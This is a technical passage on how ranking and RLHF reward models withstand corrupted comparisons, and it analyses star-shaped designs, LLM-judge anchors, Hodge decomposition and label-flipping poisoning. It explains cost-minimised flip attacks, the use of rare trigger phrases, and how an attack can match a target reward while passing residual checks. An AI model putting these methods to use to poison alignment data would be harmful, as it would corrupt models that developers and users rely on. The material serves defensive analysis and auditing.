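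Published tolerances also vary because some are measured in experiments and others are proved. In Candes and Tao's experiments, least absolute deviations recovered the unknowns exactly with up to about 17% of the measurements corrupted when there were two measurements per unknown, and 34% when there were four. For random normal matrices of these sizes, their theorem guarantees recovery only up to 0.023% and 0.036%. The experiments did not use the worst possible errors, and Candes and Tao call their bounds overly pessimistic.

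Inserted comparisons are more dangerous with features than on a graph. On a graph, an inserted edge adds one to the corrupted side of each cut it crosses, just as an altered edge does. With features, the attacker may be able to choose a long difference vector. In the politeness example, the honest comparisons have a total |x·h| of at most 10.9, so one inserted pair that differs by 11 points of politeness would outweigh them all. Flores and Briceño-Arias report more generally that if an attacker can replace the difference vectors as well as the records, least absolute deviations is not guaranteed to withstand any positive share of corrupted data. Limiting the length of feature vectors helps, but it helps least in directions where the honest sum is small.

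### Why the ordinary fit fails earlier

A clean majority of records does not protect a maximum likelihood fit from corruption. Suppose ten groups of annotators judge the same pair and the true preference is even. If one group reports 90% for the first response, the pooled share is 54% and the fitted gap is 0.16. With four such groups, the share is 66% and the gap is 0.66. Least absolute deviations returns a gap of exactly 0 in both cases, because at least six of the ten records still show an even match. The likelihood fit matches total wins, so every altered record moves it. This explains the steady rise in error that Agarwal and colleagues observed.

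A least-squares fit to the log-odds, such as the method of Saha and Rajkumar, is even more vulnerable to corruption. Flores and Briceño-Arias note that a single extreme measurement can move a least-squares fit without limit. The Bradley–Terry likelihood limits the influence of any one record, because a win share cannot exceed 1.

Replacing the fit does not solve the problem for reward data, because the majority conditions assume that most records are completely clean. An attacker who flips individual labels can alter every record slightly. Changing an honest 50–50 record to 60–40 takes 10 flips in 100, and the result looks the same as an honest 60–40 preference. In the five-item example, if each pair met 100 times, the attack would take about 88 flips among 700 labels. A smaller shift in the scores of items 1 and 2 would take fewer flips.

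Most reward data have only one label per pair, so there is no recorded gap to check. An honest but unusual judgement looks the same as a flipped label, and the only evidence against either comes from other pairs with similar difference vectors. If the attacker flips a few labels among those pairs, a robust fit cannot restore the exact weights and can only limit how far they move.

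## Star-shaped designs and shared reference responses

In a star-shaped design, every comparison is between one item, the hub, and one of the others, the leaves. A star connects N items with N − 1 pairs, rather than the N(N − 1)/2 of a full round robin, and estimates the scores nearly as well. But only one pair joins each leaf to the rest of the graph, so a false record of that pair cannot be checked against other comparisons.

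### How well a star estimates

Shah and colleagues show that when m comparisons are spread evenly over the star's edges, the Laplacian has the eigenvalue 0 once, m/(N − 1) N − 2 times, and mN/(N − 1) once. The spectral gap is therefore m/(N − 1), half that of the complete graph. No graph with m comparisons can have a larger gap than the complete graph, because the eigenvalues add up to 2m and one of them is zero. The factor of two does not change the order of the minimax bounds.

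The resistances show where the factor of two arises. The figures below assume 100 items, 9,900 comparisons and evenly matched opponents.

| | Star | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per compared pair | 100 | 2 |
| Spectral gap | 100 | 200 |
| Resistance between hub and leaf | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Resistance between two leaves | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Shift in the gap of a pair when one of its labels flips | 0.04 | 0.04 |
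| Comparisons that cross the cut around one leaf | 100 | 198 |
| Pairs that cross the cut around one leaf | 1 | 99 |

The star estimates the gap between the hub and a leaf as precisely as the complete graph does. Its estimate of the gap between two leaves combines two hub-to-leaf estimates, so it has twice the variance.

In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the star's error stayed proportional to N²/m even when the true scores were the worst case for it. Bong and Rinaldo also simulated stars, with up to 20 items and 200 comparisons between the hub and each leaf. As the spread of the true scores widened, Bong and Rinaldo's error bound followed the error's growth more closely than Shah and colleagues' bound did. Both bounds looked loose as the number of items grew. Bong and Rinaldo's simulations do not show how a star compares with a complete graph, because their complete graphs had up to 100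 items and only five comparisons per pair.

Large differences in quality are a greater problem for a star than for a round robin. In a star, Ford's condition requires every leaf to have both beaten the hub and lost to it. If the hub wins 95% of its matches and meets each leaf 20 times, a leaf has a 36% chance of never winning, in which case its fitted score is minus infinity. In a round robin, the same item could still win against weaker opponents.

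### Nothing to check a leaf against

The fitted gap between a leaf and the hub is the log-odds of their record. A star with 100 items has 99 records and 99 gaps to estimate, so the Bradley–Terry model always reproduces the records exactly. A round robin has 4,950 records for the same 99 gaps, and the 4,851 surplus records can be used to test whether the model fits. A star also has no cycles, so Agarwal and colleagues' filter, which looks for inconsistent cycles, cannot detect anything in it.

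The star's fragility depends on what an attacker can alter. If the attacker flips labels one at a time, a star is only about twice as easy to corrupt as a round robin. In the 100-item example, changing a leaf's record from 50–50 to 60–40 takes 10 flips and raises its score by 0.4 relative to every other item. The same rise in the round robin takes about 20 flips spread over different opponents.

If the attacker can falsify the whole record of a pair, the designs differ far more. In the star, one falsified record sets a leaf's score, while in the round robin the attacker would have to falsify 50 of an item's 99 records to violate the majority condition. A pair's whole record can be wrong when one annotator judges all the repeats, or when an automatic judge is consistently biased for or against one of the two items. Repeating the comparison with the same judge then adds no protection.

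The damage does stay local. A false record moves one leaf relative to all the other items and leaves the gaps among them unchanged.

A second hub adds cycles without reducing precision. In the two-hub example of Han and colleagues, with r comparisons between each hub and each leaf, the resistance between two leaves is 1/r, exactly as in a star with 2r comparisons per leaf. The gap between the two hubs can now be estimated through any leaf, and these estimates should agree. If one of a leaf's records is falsified, its estimate differs from the others, which identifies the leaf but not which of its two records is false. With three hubs, the leaf's two clean records form a majority.

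### Leaderboards with one anchor

Benchmarks for language models often use a star-shaped design to save money. A language model acts as the judge and compares each model's answers with those of one fixed model, called the anchor. Arena-Hard works this way, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a run with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the anchor. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, which helps counter a bias towards the first or second answer but adds no new pair of models to the comparison graph.

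Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much accuracy a star loses compared with a complete graph. They had a judge compare all pairs of 22 language models on 750 prompts, then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one anchor, taking each model as the anchor in turn. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the all-pairs ranking had a τ of 0.495 with a ranking from human votes. The single-anchor rankings averaged 0.480 using about a tenth of the comparisons, which supports the theory that a star is nearly as good as a complete graph.

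The average hides large differences between anchors:

| Anchor | Agreement with the all-pairs ranking | Agreement with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick Instruct | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor on both measures, and weak models such as Llama 4 Maverick were also poor anchors. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compare. This is the effect of the factor p(1 − p). Agreement with the all-pairs ranking is slightly inflated because that ranking includes the anchor's own comparisons, but agreement with human votes shows the same pattern.

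Using more anchors raised the agreement and reduced its variation, but replacing the strongest model with a typical one as the anchor helped more than adding anchors. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares every target model with several reference models and the references with one another, but never compares two targets. The comparisons among references calibrate how the judge's preferences relate to differences in capability. Each target also has several records that can be checked against one another.

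Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the anchor, the judge and the number of prompts, but they did not falsify any labels. Their results therefore support the star's accuracy but provide little evidence about its resistance to tampering. The argument here for that resistance rests on the structure of the graph. They also note that language-model judges sometimes break transitivity, preferring A to B and B to C but C to A. A star with one anchor cannot reveal such a cycle, because it never compares two leaves.

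### A fixed reference response with features

The hub corresponds, in a reward model, to a reference response that annotators compare with many others. The calculations in the rest of this section follow from the definitions and are not published theorems about reward models.

Let φ₀ be the feature vector of the reference, and let μ and Cov(φ) be the mean and covariance of the feature vectors of the other responses. Each difference vector is x = φ − φ₀, and the average of xxᵀ is

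Cov(φ) + (μ − φ₀)(μ − φ₀)ᵀ.

If annotators instead compare two responses drawn independently, the average is 2Cov(φ), because both responses vary. The second term in the reference design's average adds coverage only along the line from φ₀ to μ. In every direction perpendicular to that line, the reference design has half the coverage of random pairs. With at least two features and random pairs as the test distribution, its connectivity degree is therefore exactly 1/2. The same factor of two separates the star's spectral gap from that of the complete graph.

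The loss can be smaller when each prompt has its own reference. The formula then applies to each prompt separately, and the second term can point in a different direction for each one. If each reference is a random response to its prompt, the second term averages to Cov(φ), and the total is 2Cov(φ), as for random pairs. The full loss remains if the reference is close to the average response at every prompt, or differs from it in the same way each time, as it might if one model with a distinctive style wrote all the references.

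The design covariance also leaves out p(1 − p), so it doesn't show how much information is lost when the reference is much better or worse than the other responses. Suppose the responses are evenly matched with one another but each beats the reference 95% of the time. A comparison with the reference then gives 0.0475 units of information per unit of coverage, compared with 0.25 for a random pair. Because the reference design also has half the coverage, random pairs are more than ten times as informative in most directions. The advice to choose a mediocre anchor therefore applies to reference responses too.

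Features remove the star's worst weakness, that each leaf's score depends only on its own record. Suppose the reference has feature vector (0, 0) for detail and politeness, and the other three responses have (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The difference vectors are the same as in the three-prompt example, so each comparison again has leverage 2/3, instead of the 1 it would have in a star of item scores, and the three recorded gaps can be inconsistent with one another.

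The protection grows with the number of comparisons, since the average leverage falls, but it depends on the features capturing what makes a response good. Responses no longer have their own scores, so the model can't represent any quality that the features miss.

### Rare features behave like leaves

Average leverage can be low even when some directions depend on only a few comparisons. Suppose a feature, such as a particular phrase, appears in one response in 10,000 and not in the reference. Among 160,000 comparisons with the reference, about 16 have a nonzero entry for that feature, and only those provide direct evidence about its weight. If the feature appears in just one compared response, that comparison has leverage 1 and its label alone determines the weight, just as a leaf's record determines its score.

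If the response with the feature won all 16 comparisons and the other features balanced out, flipping eight labels would bring the weight to zero. Random pairs would contain the feature about 32 times, because each comparison draws two responses. An attacker would then have to flip about twice as many labels, but both numbers are tiny next to 160,000.

The consequences are worse than for a leaf because the error affects every later response that contains the feature. This is why a rare trigger phrase in poisoned data is useful to an attacker.

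A reference containing the rare feature does not solve the problem. Nearly every difference vector would then have −1 in that position, so the feature's effect could be separated from a general liking or dislike of the reference only through the few comparisons in which the other response also has the feature.

### Errors about the reference

An error in judging the hub changes only the hub's score, so the gaps between the leaves' scores, and therefore their order, stay the same. In a feature-based model, the hub has no score of its own, so the error changes the shared weights instead.

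Suppose people care about neither detail nor politeness, and all responses are equally good. Half of them have one more point of detail than the reference and half have three more, while politeness varies evenly around the reference's level. But the judge dislikes something about the reference that the features do not record, so the reference loses 73% of its comparisons. The best fit then gives detail a weight of 0.41, because every response that beat the reference was more detailed. At a new prompt, the model gives a response with two more points of detail a 69% chance of beating an equally good one. If the data had consisted of random pairs, the judge's dislike would have affected only the few comparisons that included the reference.

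Adding a constant term to the model, which acts as the reference's own score, corrects this because the constant absorbs the dislike and the weight on detail returns to zero. But the comparisons lose the extra coverage along the line from φ₀ to μ, so the coverage of the weights is Cov(φ), which is half that of random pairs in every direction.

### One chosen answer against several rejected ones

A small star also appears within a single prompt when a developer pairs the best of several answers with each of the others. Each of UltraFeedback's rankings of four answers could be split this way into three comparisons. For item scores, this star has a spectral gap of 1, while comparing all six pairs would give a gap of 4. The gap per comparison is therefore 1/3 for the star and 2/3 for all pairs, again a factor of two.

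One choice of the best answer among four determines three labels. If someone replaces the chosen answer A with D, the comparisons "A beats B, C and D" become "D beats A, B and C". When the model starts from even odds, this shifts the gradient by 2(φ_A − φ_D), twice as much as flipping a single comparison between A and D. With K answers the factor is K/2, so one false choice has more influence when there are more rejected answers.

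Using all six pairs does not help if they come from the same ranking, because pairs taken from a single ranking always agree with one another, even when the ranking is false. The cycles that the pairs form provide a check only if separate judgements produced the pairs.

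## Hodge components: which part of a label change the fitted model sees

If item scores fully explain a set of comparisons, the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C equals the gap from A to C. Real data rarely satisfy this. The Hodge decomposition, which Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye brought into statistical ranking with HodgeRank, splits any set of recorded gaps into a part that item scores reproduce exactly and a cyclic part that no scores can reproduce. The same split applies to tampering with the data, separating changes that move the fitted scores from changes that only make the fit worse.

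### Splitting a triangle

Suppose people compare each pair of A, B and C equally often, and the log-odds put A ahead of both B and C by 0.1, with B and C tied. The scores 0.1, 0 and 0 reproduce these gaps. An attacker then alters the record of B against C so that B leads by 0.5. The gaps around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A now sum to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5 instead of zero. The least-squares fit removes a third of this excess from each of the three gaps.

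| Pair | Recorded gap | Part that scores reproduce | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| B over C | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| A over C | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.17 |

B now ranks above A, although the attacker changed no comparison that includes A, and A still wins most of its comparisons with B. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses gaps in the same proportions to show that honest annotators can also cause this reversal if they notice differences more easily in some pairs than in others.

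The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole. The attacker's change of 0.5 has a squared size of 0.25, of which two thirds is expressible and one third is cyclic. Whenever a change affects a single comparison, the expressible share of its squared size equals that comparison's leverage, which is two thirds for an edge in a triangle. A comparison with leverage 1, such as the one between C and D in the four-item graph, belongs to no cycle, so any change to its record is fully reflected in the scores.

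### Cycles in feature space

The three pairs in the three-prompt example share no responses, so their comparison graph has no cycles. Item scores can therefore reproduce any three gaps. But with only detail and politeness as features, the first and third gaps must add up to the second, as they do on the triangle of P, Q and R.

Recorded gaps of 1, 1 and 1 break this condition. Their expressible part is (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), which comes from a weight of 2/3 on each feature, and the remainder is (1/3, −1/3, 1/3). This remainder would be a cycle on the triangle, but in the three-prompt data it is a pattern of ordinary scores that detail and politeness cannot express. People could sensibly produce it by caring about some other quality.

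In general, the features split the records of m comparisons into three mutually orthogonal parts. The table gives the dimension of each part, assuming 4,096 features for the two real data sets and all six pairs for each prompt from UltraFeedback's rankings.

| Data | Comparisons | Expressible with the features | Other score patterns | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-prompt example | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
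| HH-RLHF | 160,000 | at most 4,096 | at least 155,904 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback, all pairs | 384,000 | at most 4,096 | at least 187,904 | 192,000 |

HH-RLHF's comparison graph has no cycles, but a linear reward can express at most 2.6% of the dimensions along which its labels can change. If someone alters one comparison at random, a linear reward can express on average at most 2.6% of the squared size of the change. An attacker who chooses which comparisons to alter can make that share much larger.

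### The labels enter only through Xᵀy

For a linear reward with labels yᵢ of 0 or 1, the log-likelihood is

Σ [ yᵢ θᵀxᵢ − log(1 + e^(θᵀxᵢ)) ] = θᵀ(Xᵀy) − Σ log(1 + e^(θᵀxᵢ)).

The last sum does not involve the labels, so they affect the fit only through the d numbers in Xᵀy, a sufficient statistic. Any two sets of labels with the same Xᵀy therefore lead to the same fitted weights. This remains true with a penalty on large weights, because the penalty does not involve the labels either.

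For item scores, Xᵀy equals each item's number of wins plus a constant that does not depend on the labels. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results still leaves each item with one win, so the three flips do not change the scores. Likewise, in the three-prompt example, the labels (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) both give Xᵀy = (1, 1) and a fit of θ = (0, 0).

Let δ be the change an attacker makes to the labels. The fit depends on δ only through Xᵀδ, so the part of δ orthogonal to the columns of X, called the inexpressible part, does not change the weights, however large it is. This result is exact even though the logistic model is nonlinear.

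The exact result concerns labels and win shares, while the triangle calculation split log-odds. Xing proves that the two calculations nearly agree when the log-odds are small. The difference between the Bradley–Terry fit and the least-squares projection of the log-odds shrinks with the cube of the log-odds' size.

### The cheapest equivalent attack

Suppose people judge each pair in the three-prompt example 100 times and split evenly. An attacker flips 30 labels at the first prompt and 30 at the third, all in favour of the first response, so Xᵀδ is (30, 30). Flipping 30 labels the same way at the second prompt alone also gives (30, 30). Both attacks change the fitted weights for detail and politeness to 0.42 each, but the first takes 60 flips and the second takes 30. On the triangle, both attacks give P 30 more wins and Q 30 fewer, and leave R's total unchanged.

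Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) build a general theory from this redundancy in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. The attacker is an annotator who flips labels to steer training to a particular reward function. The theory makes the idealised assumptions that a pair's win share can take any value between 0 and 1 and that the developer minimises the expected loss exactly.

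Let y⁰ be the honest win shares and yᴬ the shares after some attack that reaches the target. Their Theorem 1 states that the cheapest attack with the same result solves

minimise the size of δ, subject to Xᵀδ = Xᵀ(yᴬ − y⁰) and 0 ≤ y⁰ + δ ≤ 1.

If we measure the size of δ by the number of flips, this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The theorem assumes that the training difference vectors span the differences between all possible responses, which makes the target unique.

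The bounds on the minimum number of flips are based on the expressible part of the original attack, e = P(yᴬ − y⁰), where P projects onto the columns of X. The minimum is at least |e|²/max|eᵢ|, because any δ satisfying the constraint has the same expressible part e, so eᵀδ = |e|², and eᵀδ is at most max|eᵢ| times the total number of flips. If the shares y⁰ + e all stay between 0 and 1, e is itself a permitted attack, so Σ|eᵢ| is an upper bound. If some shares fall outside that range, the upper bound comes from a mixture of e and the original attack.

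In the example, the expressible part of the 60-flip attack is (10, 20, 10), counted in labels. The lower bound is 600/20 = 30 and the upper bound is 10 + 20 + 10 = 40. The true minimum is 30, which equals the lower bound.

The upper bound is of little use when each pair has only one label. Every honest share is then 0 or 1, so e almost always pushes some shares out of range, and if the original attack also uses whole flips, the mixture reduces to that attack. The lower bound still holds. Kusaka and colleagues propose using it to judge how much damage an untrusted annotator could do. An annotator who controls k labels cannot reach any target whose lower bound is above k. A target with a lower bound of k or less may still be out of reach, because the linear program can choose any label in the data set, while a real annotator can falsify only the labels assigned to them.

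### When the savings appear

To measure the reduction in flipped labels, Kusaka and colleagues drew feature vectors from a normal distribution and generated two kinds of attack. One flipped 10% of the labels at random. The other adapted RLHFPoison, a published method for making language models write longer answers, to raise the reward of responses with a high value of the first feature. They then solved the linear program, rounded the result to whole labels and refitted the reward, using five random data sets per setting.

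Savings appeared once there were more than about five times as many comparisons as features. They then grew in proportion to the number of comparisons for the random flips, and more slowly for RLHFPoison. The minimum cost always lay between the lower bound and Σ|eᵢ|, which differed by a factor of three or four.

Sparse recovery theory offers an explanation for this threshold, which the paper does not explain. With few comparisons per feature, a small set of flips is usually the smallest label change that produces its Xᵀδ, for the same reason that Candes and Tao's linear program can recover sparse errors. With many comparisons per feature, smaller changes can produce the same Xᵀδ. For normally distributed features and randomly placed flips, a calculation based on this theory puts the transition at about 3.9 comparisons per feature when 10% of the labels flip, and at about 19 when 1% flip.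 The figure of five therefore depends on the size of the original attack. HH-RLHF has about 39 comparisons per feature with 4,096-dimensional embeddings.

Rounding does some damage, which Kusaka and colleagues measure by comparing the reward predictions after the full attack with those after the version that takes less computation. With one label per pair and a large enough data set, the average difference was around a tenth of the attack's effect, and it was smaller with more labels per pair. The damage may stay limited because, by a standard property of linear programs, there is always an optimal solution in which at most d comparisons change by a fraction of a label, while every other label stays as it is or flips completely. When m is much larger than d, rounding therefore affects only a small share of the comparisons.

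### Richer features and the cost of a target

Kusaka and colleagues also prove that richer features never reduce the minimum label change needed to reach a target reward, provided that the richer set can express everything the other set can on the training comparisons and both can express the target. Every additional feature adds an equation to Xᵀδ = Xᵀ(yᴬ − y⁰), which leaves the attacker fewer alternatives. They conclude that more features make a model more robust to label flips, but under the theorem the minimum change may stay the same.

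Adding a third feature to the three-prompt example raises the number of flips the attacker needs from 30 to about 40. Suppose the two responses to the first prompt also differ in correctness, so that the three difference vectors are linearly independent. The target is still a weight of 0.42 on detail and on politeness, with no weight on correctness. These weights imply win shares of about 60%, 70% and 60%, and because the difference vectors are independent, no other shares produce them.

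Richer features also let the attacker reach more targets. With three features, an attack can raise the gap at the second prompt and leave the other two gaps unchanged, which is impossible with two features.

The theorem concerns attackers who want one complete reward function. Many attackers would care about a single behaviour and accept any reward that produces it, and for them adding a feature can instead reduce the number of flips needed. Raising the gap at the first prompt by 0.4 takes about 15 flips with two features, because the comparisons at the other prompts counteract the change. With three features they no longer do, and 10 flips are enough. Similarly, a rare phrase can have its own weight only if it has its own feature, and a few flips can then set that weight.

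With a small set of features, an attacker can therefore produce each reachable reward with less poisoning, but the honest comparisons also jointly constrain each gap, which makes any one gap harder to change. Whether a larger set protects the model depends on how well the comparisons cover its additional directions, which the theorem does not address. The theorem also assumes fixed features, and Kusaka and colleagues separately treat embeddings that change during training.

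### Whole flips

When each pair has one label, an attacker can only flip the label or leave it alone. Yang and colleagues study this discrete version for direct preference optimisation. Each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, and the attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts cancel the honest gradient at the target. For a linear reward without a penalty, this is the constraint of Kusaka and colleagues with δ restricted to whole labels. The linear program drops that restriction, so it gives a lower bound on the number of flips.

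The restriction makes the problem much harder. Deciding whether any set of flips reaches a given target is NP-hard in general, and most targets cannot be reached exactly. With one label per pair, the three-prompt example has eight possible sets of labels but only seven possible values of Xᵀy, so an attacker can produce at most seven fitted rewards, even with a penalty that keeps them all finite.

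An approximate match may be good enough. Yang and colleagues show that if the flips leave a gradient of length ε at the target, the trained weights end up within ε/c of the target, where c is the smallest curvature of the penalised loss. In a weakly constrained direction, most of the curvature comes from the penalty, so a small mismatch can leave the weights far from the target. An attacker can move the weights easily in such a direction but has less control over where they end up.

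They also give certificates that rule out every attack with K flips, whatever method the attacker uses. One certificate depends on the similarity of the shifts. If the longest shift has length b and the cosine similarity between any two shifts is at most μ in absolute value, K flips can move the gradient by at most

b·√(K + μK(K − 1)).

With b = 1, the limit for 100 flips is 10 if all shifts are orthogonal, about 46 if μ is 0.2, and 100 if μ is 1. No attack with K flips can reach a target whose gradient is longer than this limit. However, μ is the largest similarity in the data set, so one pair of nearly identical comparisons raises it to almost 1, and the limit is then essentially the sum of the shift lengths.

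A second certificate limits the shift to √K times the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the design covariance, with the loss temperature set to 1. That eigenvalue is 3 in the three-prompt example. The limit is loosest where coverage is strongest, because flips add up most in a direction that many comparisons share. But a given change of weights also produces a larger honest gradient in that direction, so cancelling it takes more flips.

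To test their two search methods, Yang and colleagues planted a known set of flips and checked whether each method could find it. On 50 comparisons from SHP, the Reddit data set, both methods recovered all seven planted flips. The resulting policy differed from the honest one by 0.224 and from the target by 0.012, measured by the sum of absolute differences in probabilities. Their synthetic tests used 20 comparisons with 64 features and 200 comparisons with 200 features. With so few comparisons per feature, the planted set is normally the only one that produces that shift. In a data set with dozens of comparisons per feature, many other sets would produce nearly the same shift, so an attacker could succeed without finding any particular set.

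### Attacks on HodgeRank

HodgeRank fits item scores by least squares. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats each recorded win as a measured gap of 1 in favour of the winner. The attacker wants a chosen candidate to come first and may add, delete or flip any number of comparisons. The attacker chooses target scores, then looks for the comparison counts closest to the original ones that satisfy HodgeRank's optimality condition at those scores. Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows all the data can make HodgeRank return the target.

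Ma and colleagues' condition resembles the constraint of Kusaka and colleagues, but their attacker can add or delete comparisons, which changes the Laplacian as well as the balance of wins. A flip changes only the balance. The two papers also measure the size of an attack differently. Ma and colleagues minimise the squared change in the share of comparisons of each type, with no limit on the total, and leave attacks with a limited budget as an open question. Their theorem therefore shows that control is possible, but not how many false comparisons it takes.

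Pure label flips leave the number of meetings between each pair fixed, so HodgeRank in this form, like the Bradley–Terry fit, depends on the labels only through each item's wins minus its losses. Reversing a cycle of results therefore changes neither method's scores. Flips that change these differences affect the two methods differently. For two items with a 99–1 record and no other opponents, a single flip lowers the Bradley–Terry gap by 0.70 but the HodgeRank gap only from 0.98 to 0.96. HodgeRank avoids the large shift, but its model cannot represent a gap above 1 between two such items.

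HodgeRank applied to log-odds does not have this sufficient statistic. In the three-prompt example, it gives weights of 0.46 when the records are 80–20, 50–50 and 80–20, but 0.42 when they are 60–40, 70–30 and 60–40. The Bradley–Terry weights are the same for both sets of records.

### What the residuals can reveal

The inexpressible part of an attack changes the residuals (the differences between the recorded and fitted win shares) but not the weights. The table compares three attacks on the three-prompt example with 100 judgements per pair. All three produce the same weights, 0.42. The misfit is Pearson's chi-square statistic with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.8 by chance 5% of the time.

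| Attack | Wins of the first response at each prompt | Flips | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips at the first and third prompts | 80, 50, 80 | 60 | 51 |
| Cheapest equivalent | 50, 80, 50 | 30 | 14 |
| Shares that the target reward predicts | 60, 70, 60 | 40 | 0.0 |

An auditor would easily notice the first two attacks. The third produces records that look exactly like those of honest people who value detail and politeness at 0.42 each, so no test of the labels alone can tell the two cases apart. It needs only ten more flips than the attack that needs the fewest. To detect it, an auditor needs outside information, such as the trusted comparisons that Min and colleagues used.

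The test also loses power when there are fewer judgements. With ten per pair, the smallest attack needs only three flips, and the misfit falls to 1.4. With one judgement per pair, a pair whose fitted probability is 50% has a residual of the same size whichever label it has, so that residual alone can't show whether the label was flipped.

Single labels also look partly cyclic even when the preferences behind them are consistent. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, and each win counts as a gap of 1. A ninth of the squared norm of these gaps is cyclic, because the first two imply a gap of 2 between A and C. A cyclic component is therefore suspicious only if it is larger than the model and sampling noise would produce.

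Xing applies such a comparison to votes from Chatbot Arena. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, the data contain 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 language models, which leaves 43 dimensions for cycles. The cyclic component makes up 4.2% of the squared size of the log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. To see how large a cyclic share noise alone would produce, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and generated new votes from it 2,000 times. The share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of them, so scores alone probably did not generate the real votes.

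The excess is real but small, and it is not evidence of tampering. Xing notes that pooling votes across prompts and annotators can also create cycles, and that the excess weakens when ties count as half a win. Because the model already fits untampered data imperfectly, a careful attacker could hide a moderate amount of label change that the model cannot express.

### Models with a cyclic component

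Because scalar scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, some researchers have replaced them with general preference models, which predict the winner of a pair without giving each response a score. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no best response, so training aims for a mixture of responses that no rival beats more than half the time.

In the three-prompt example, let φ₁ and φ₂ be the detail and politeness of the first response and φ₁′ and φ₂′ those of the second. Adding the term a(φ₁φ₂′ − φ₂φ₁′) to the predicted gap allows cycles. Swapping the responses reverses the term's sign, as it must. The term equals a, 2a and −3a at the three prompts. The model now has three independent parameters for three pairs, so it fits any records exactly. Every attack in the table above would have a misfit of zero, and the 60-flip attack and its 30-flip equivalent would no longer produce the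 same fit. Each comparison also has leverage 1 instead of 2/3, so flipping one label in an evenly split record of 100 moves the gap of its own pair by 0.04 instead of 0.027.

There is one such term for every pair of features, so 4,096 features give about 8.4 million terms, 52 times the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF. A practical model has to restrict them heavily, but any that remain can absorb noise and tampering that a scalar reward would have left in the residuals. A language model trained against the fitted preferences can then learn to exploit those errors, because training rewards whatever responses the preference model favours. This follows from the geometry, and its practical importance depends on how strongly the developer restricts the extra terms.

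The Arena votes suggest that the benefit may be modest. According to Xing's simulations, noise alone accounts for about 60% of the cyclic share, so a model that reproduced all of it would mostly be fitting noise. After a rough correction for noise, the best set of scores loses only about 0.0013 bits per comparison. However, these votes compare language models averaged over many prompts, and preferences between individual responses could be more cyclic.

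## Neural reward models, whose features move during training

The results for linear rewards assume that each response has a fixed feature vector. In practice, a language model computes those features, and training can change them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the head, the layer that turns the model's final hidden state into a score, is often linear. How much of the theory applies depends on how much of the network the developer trains and how much that part changes.

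If the developer trains only the head, the embeddings stay fixed, so the linear results apply with the final hidden state as φ. If the developer trains the whole network but its parameters stay close to their starting values, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of the score. If the parameters move far, the representation changes, so no single matrix X describes the data throughout training.

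### Similarity between two comparisons

As long as the features are fixed, a table of similarities between comparisons can replace the feature vectors. The calculations below follow from the definitions and are not published theorems about reward models.

Let k(y, v) be the dot product of the feature vectors of two prompt–response pairs, with the prompts left out of the notation. One comparison is between y and y′, and another, usually at a different prompt, is between v and v′. The dot product of their difference vectors is

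k(y, v) − k(y, v′) − k(y′, v) + k(y′, v′).

This is the similarity of the two comparisons. With one score per item, k is 1 for an item with itself and 0 for two different items. The similarity is then 2 or −2 for two comparisons of the same pair, 1 or −1 if they share one item, and 0 if they share none. With features it can take any value, even for comparisons with no response in common. In the three-prompt example the table is:

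| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table is XXᵀ, and its nonzero eigenvalues, 3 and 1, are also those of the design covariance XᵀX. The comparisons at prompts 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0 and affect each other only through the comparison at prompt 2. Similarly, opposite sides of a square comparison graph affect each other only through the other two sides.

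The influence formula also needs only the table. Call the table S, let D be the diagonal matrix of the values p(1 − p), and let s hold the similarities between a test pair and each training comparison. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ² on the weights, a label change δ moves the test gap by approximately

sᵀ(DS + I/σ²)⁻¹δ.

The size of this matrix depends on the number of comparisons, not on the number of network parameters. It would have only 225 million entries for the 15,000 comparisons used by Min and colleagues, whose matrix H was too large to invert.

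How far a flip spreads depends on the honest labels as well as on the similarity. Take two comparisons whose difference vectors have length 1 and a similarity of 0.9, with σ² = 1. If each has one label, both in favour of the first response, both fitted gaps are 0.65. Flipping one label moves that comparison's gap to −0.05 and the other gap to 0.05, so the other gap moves 86% as far. If each comparison has 100 labels, evenly split, one flip moves its own comparison's gap by 0.034 and the other by only 0.005, because the many honest labels on the other comparison limit how far its gap can move.

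### When similar responses cancel

If y and y′ have nearly the same features, the terms k(y, v) and k(y′, v) nearly cancel, and so do the other two, so the comparison has low similarity to every other comparison. For embeddings of length 1, two responses with a cosine similarity of 0.99 give a difference vector of length 0.14, compared with 1.41 for two orthogonal responses. With a prior on the weights, the upper bound on how much one flip can change any given test gap is then ten times lower for the similar pair.

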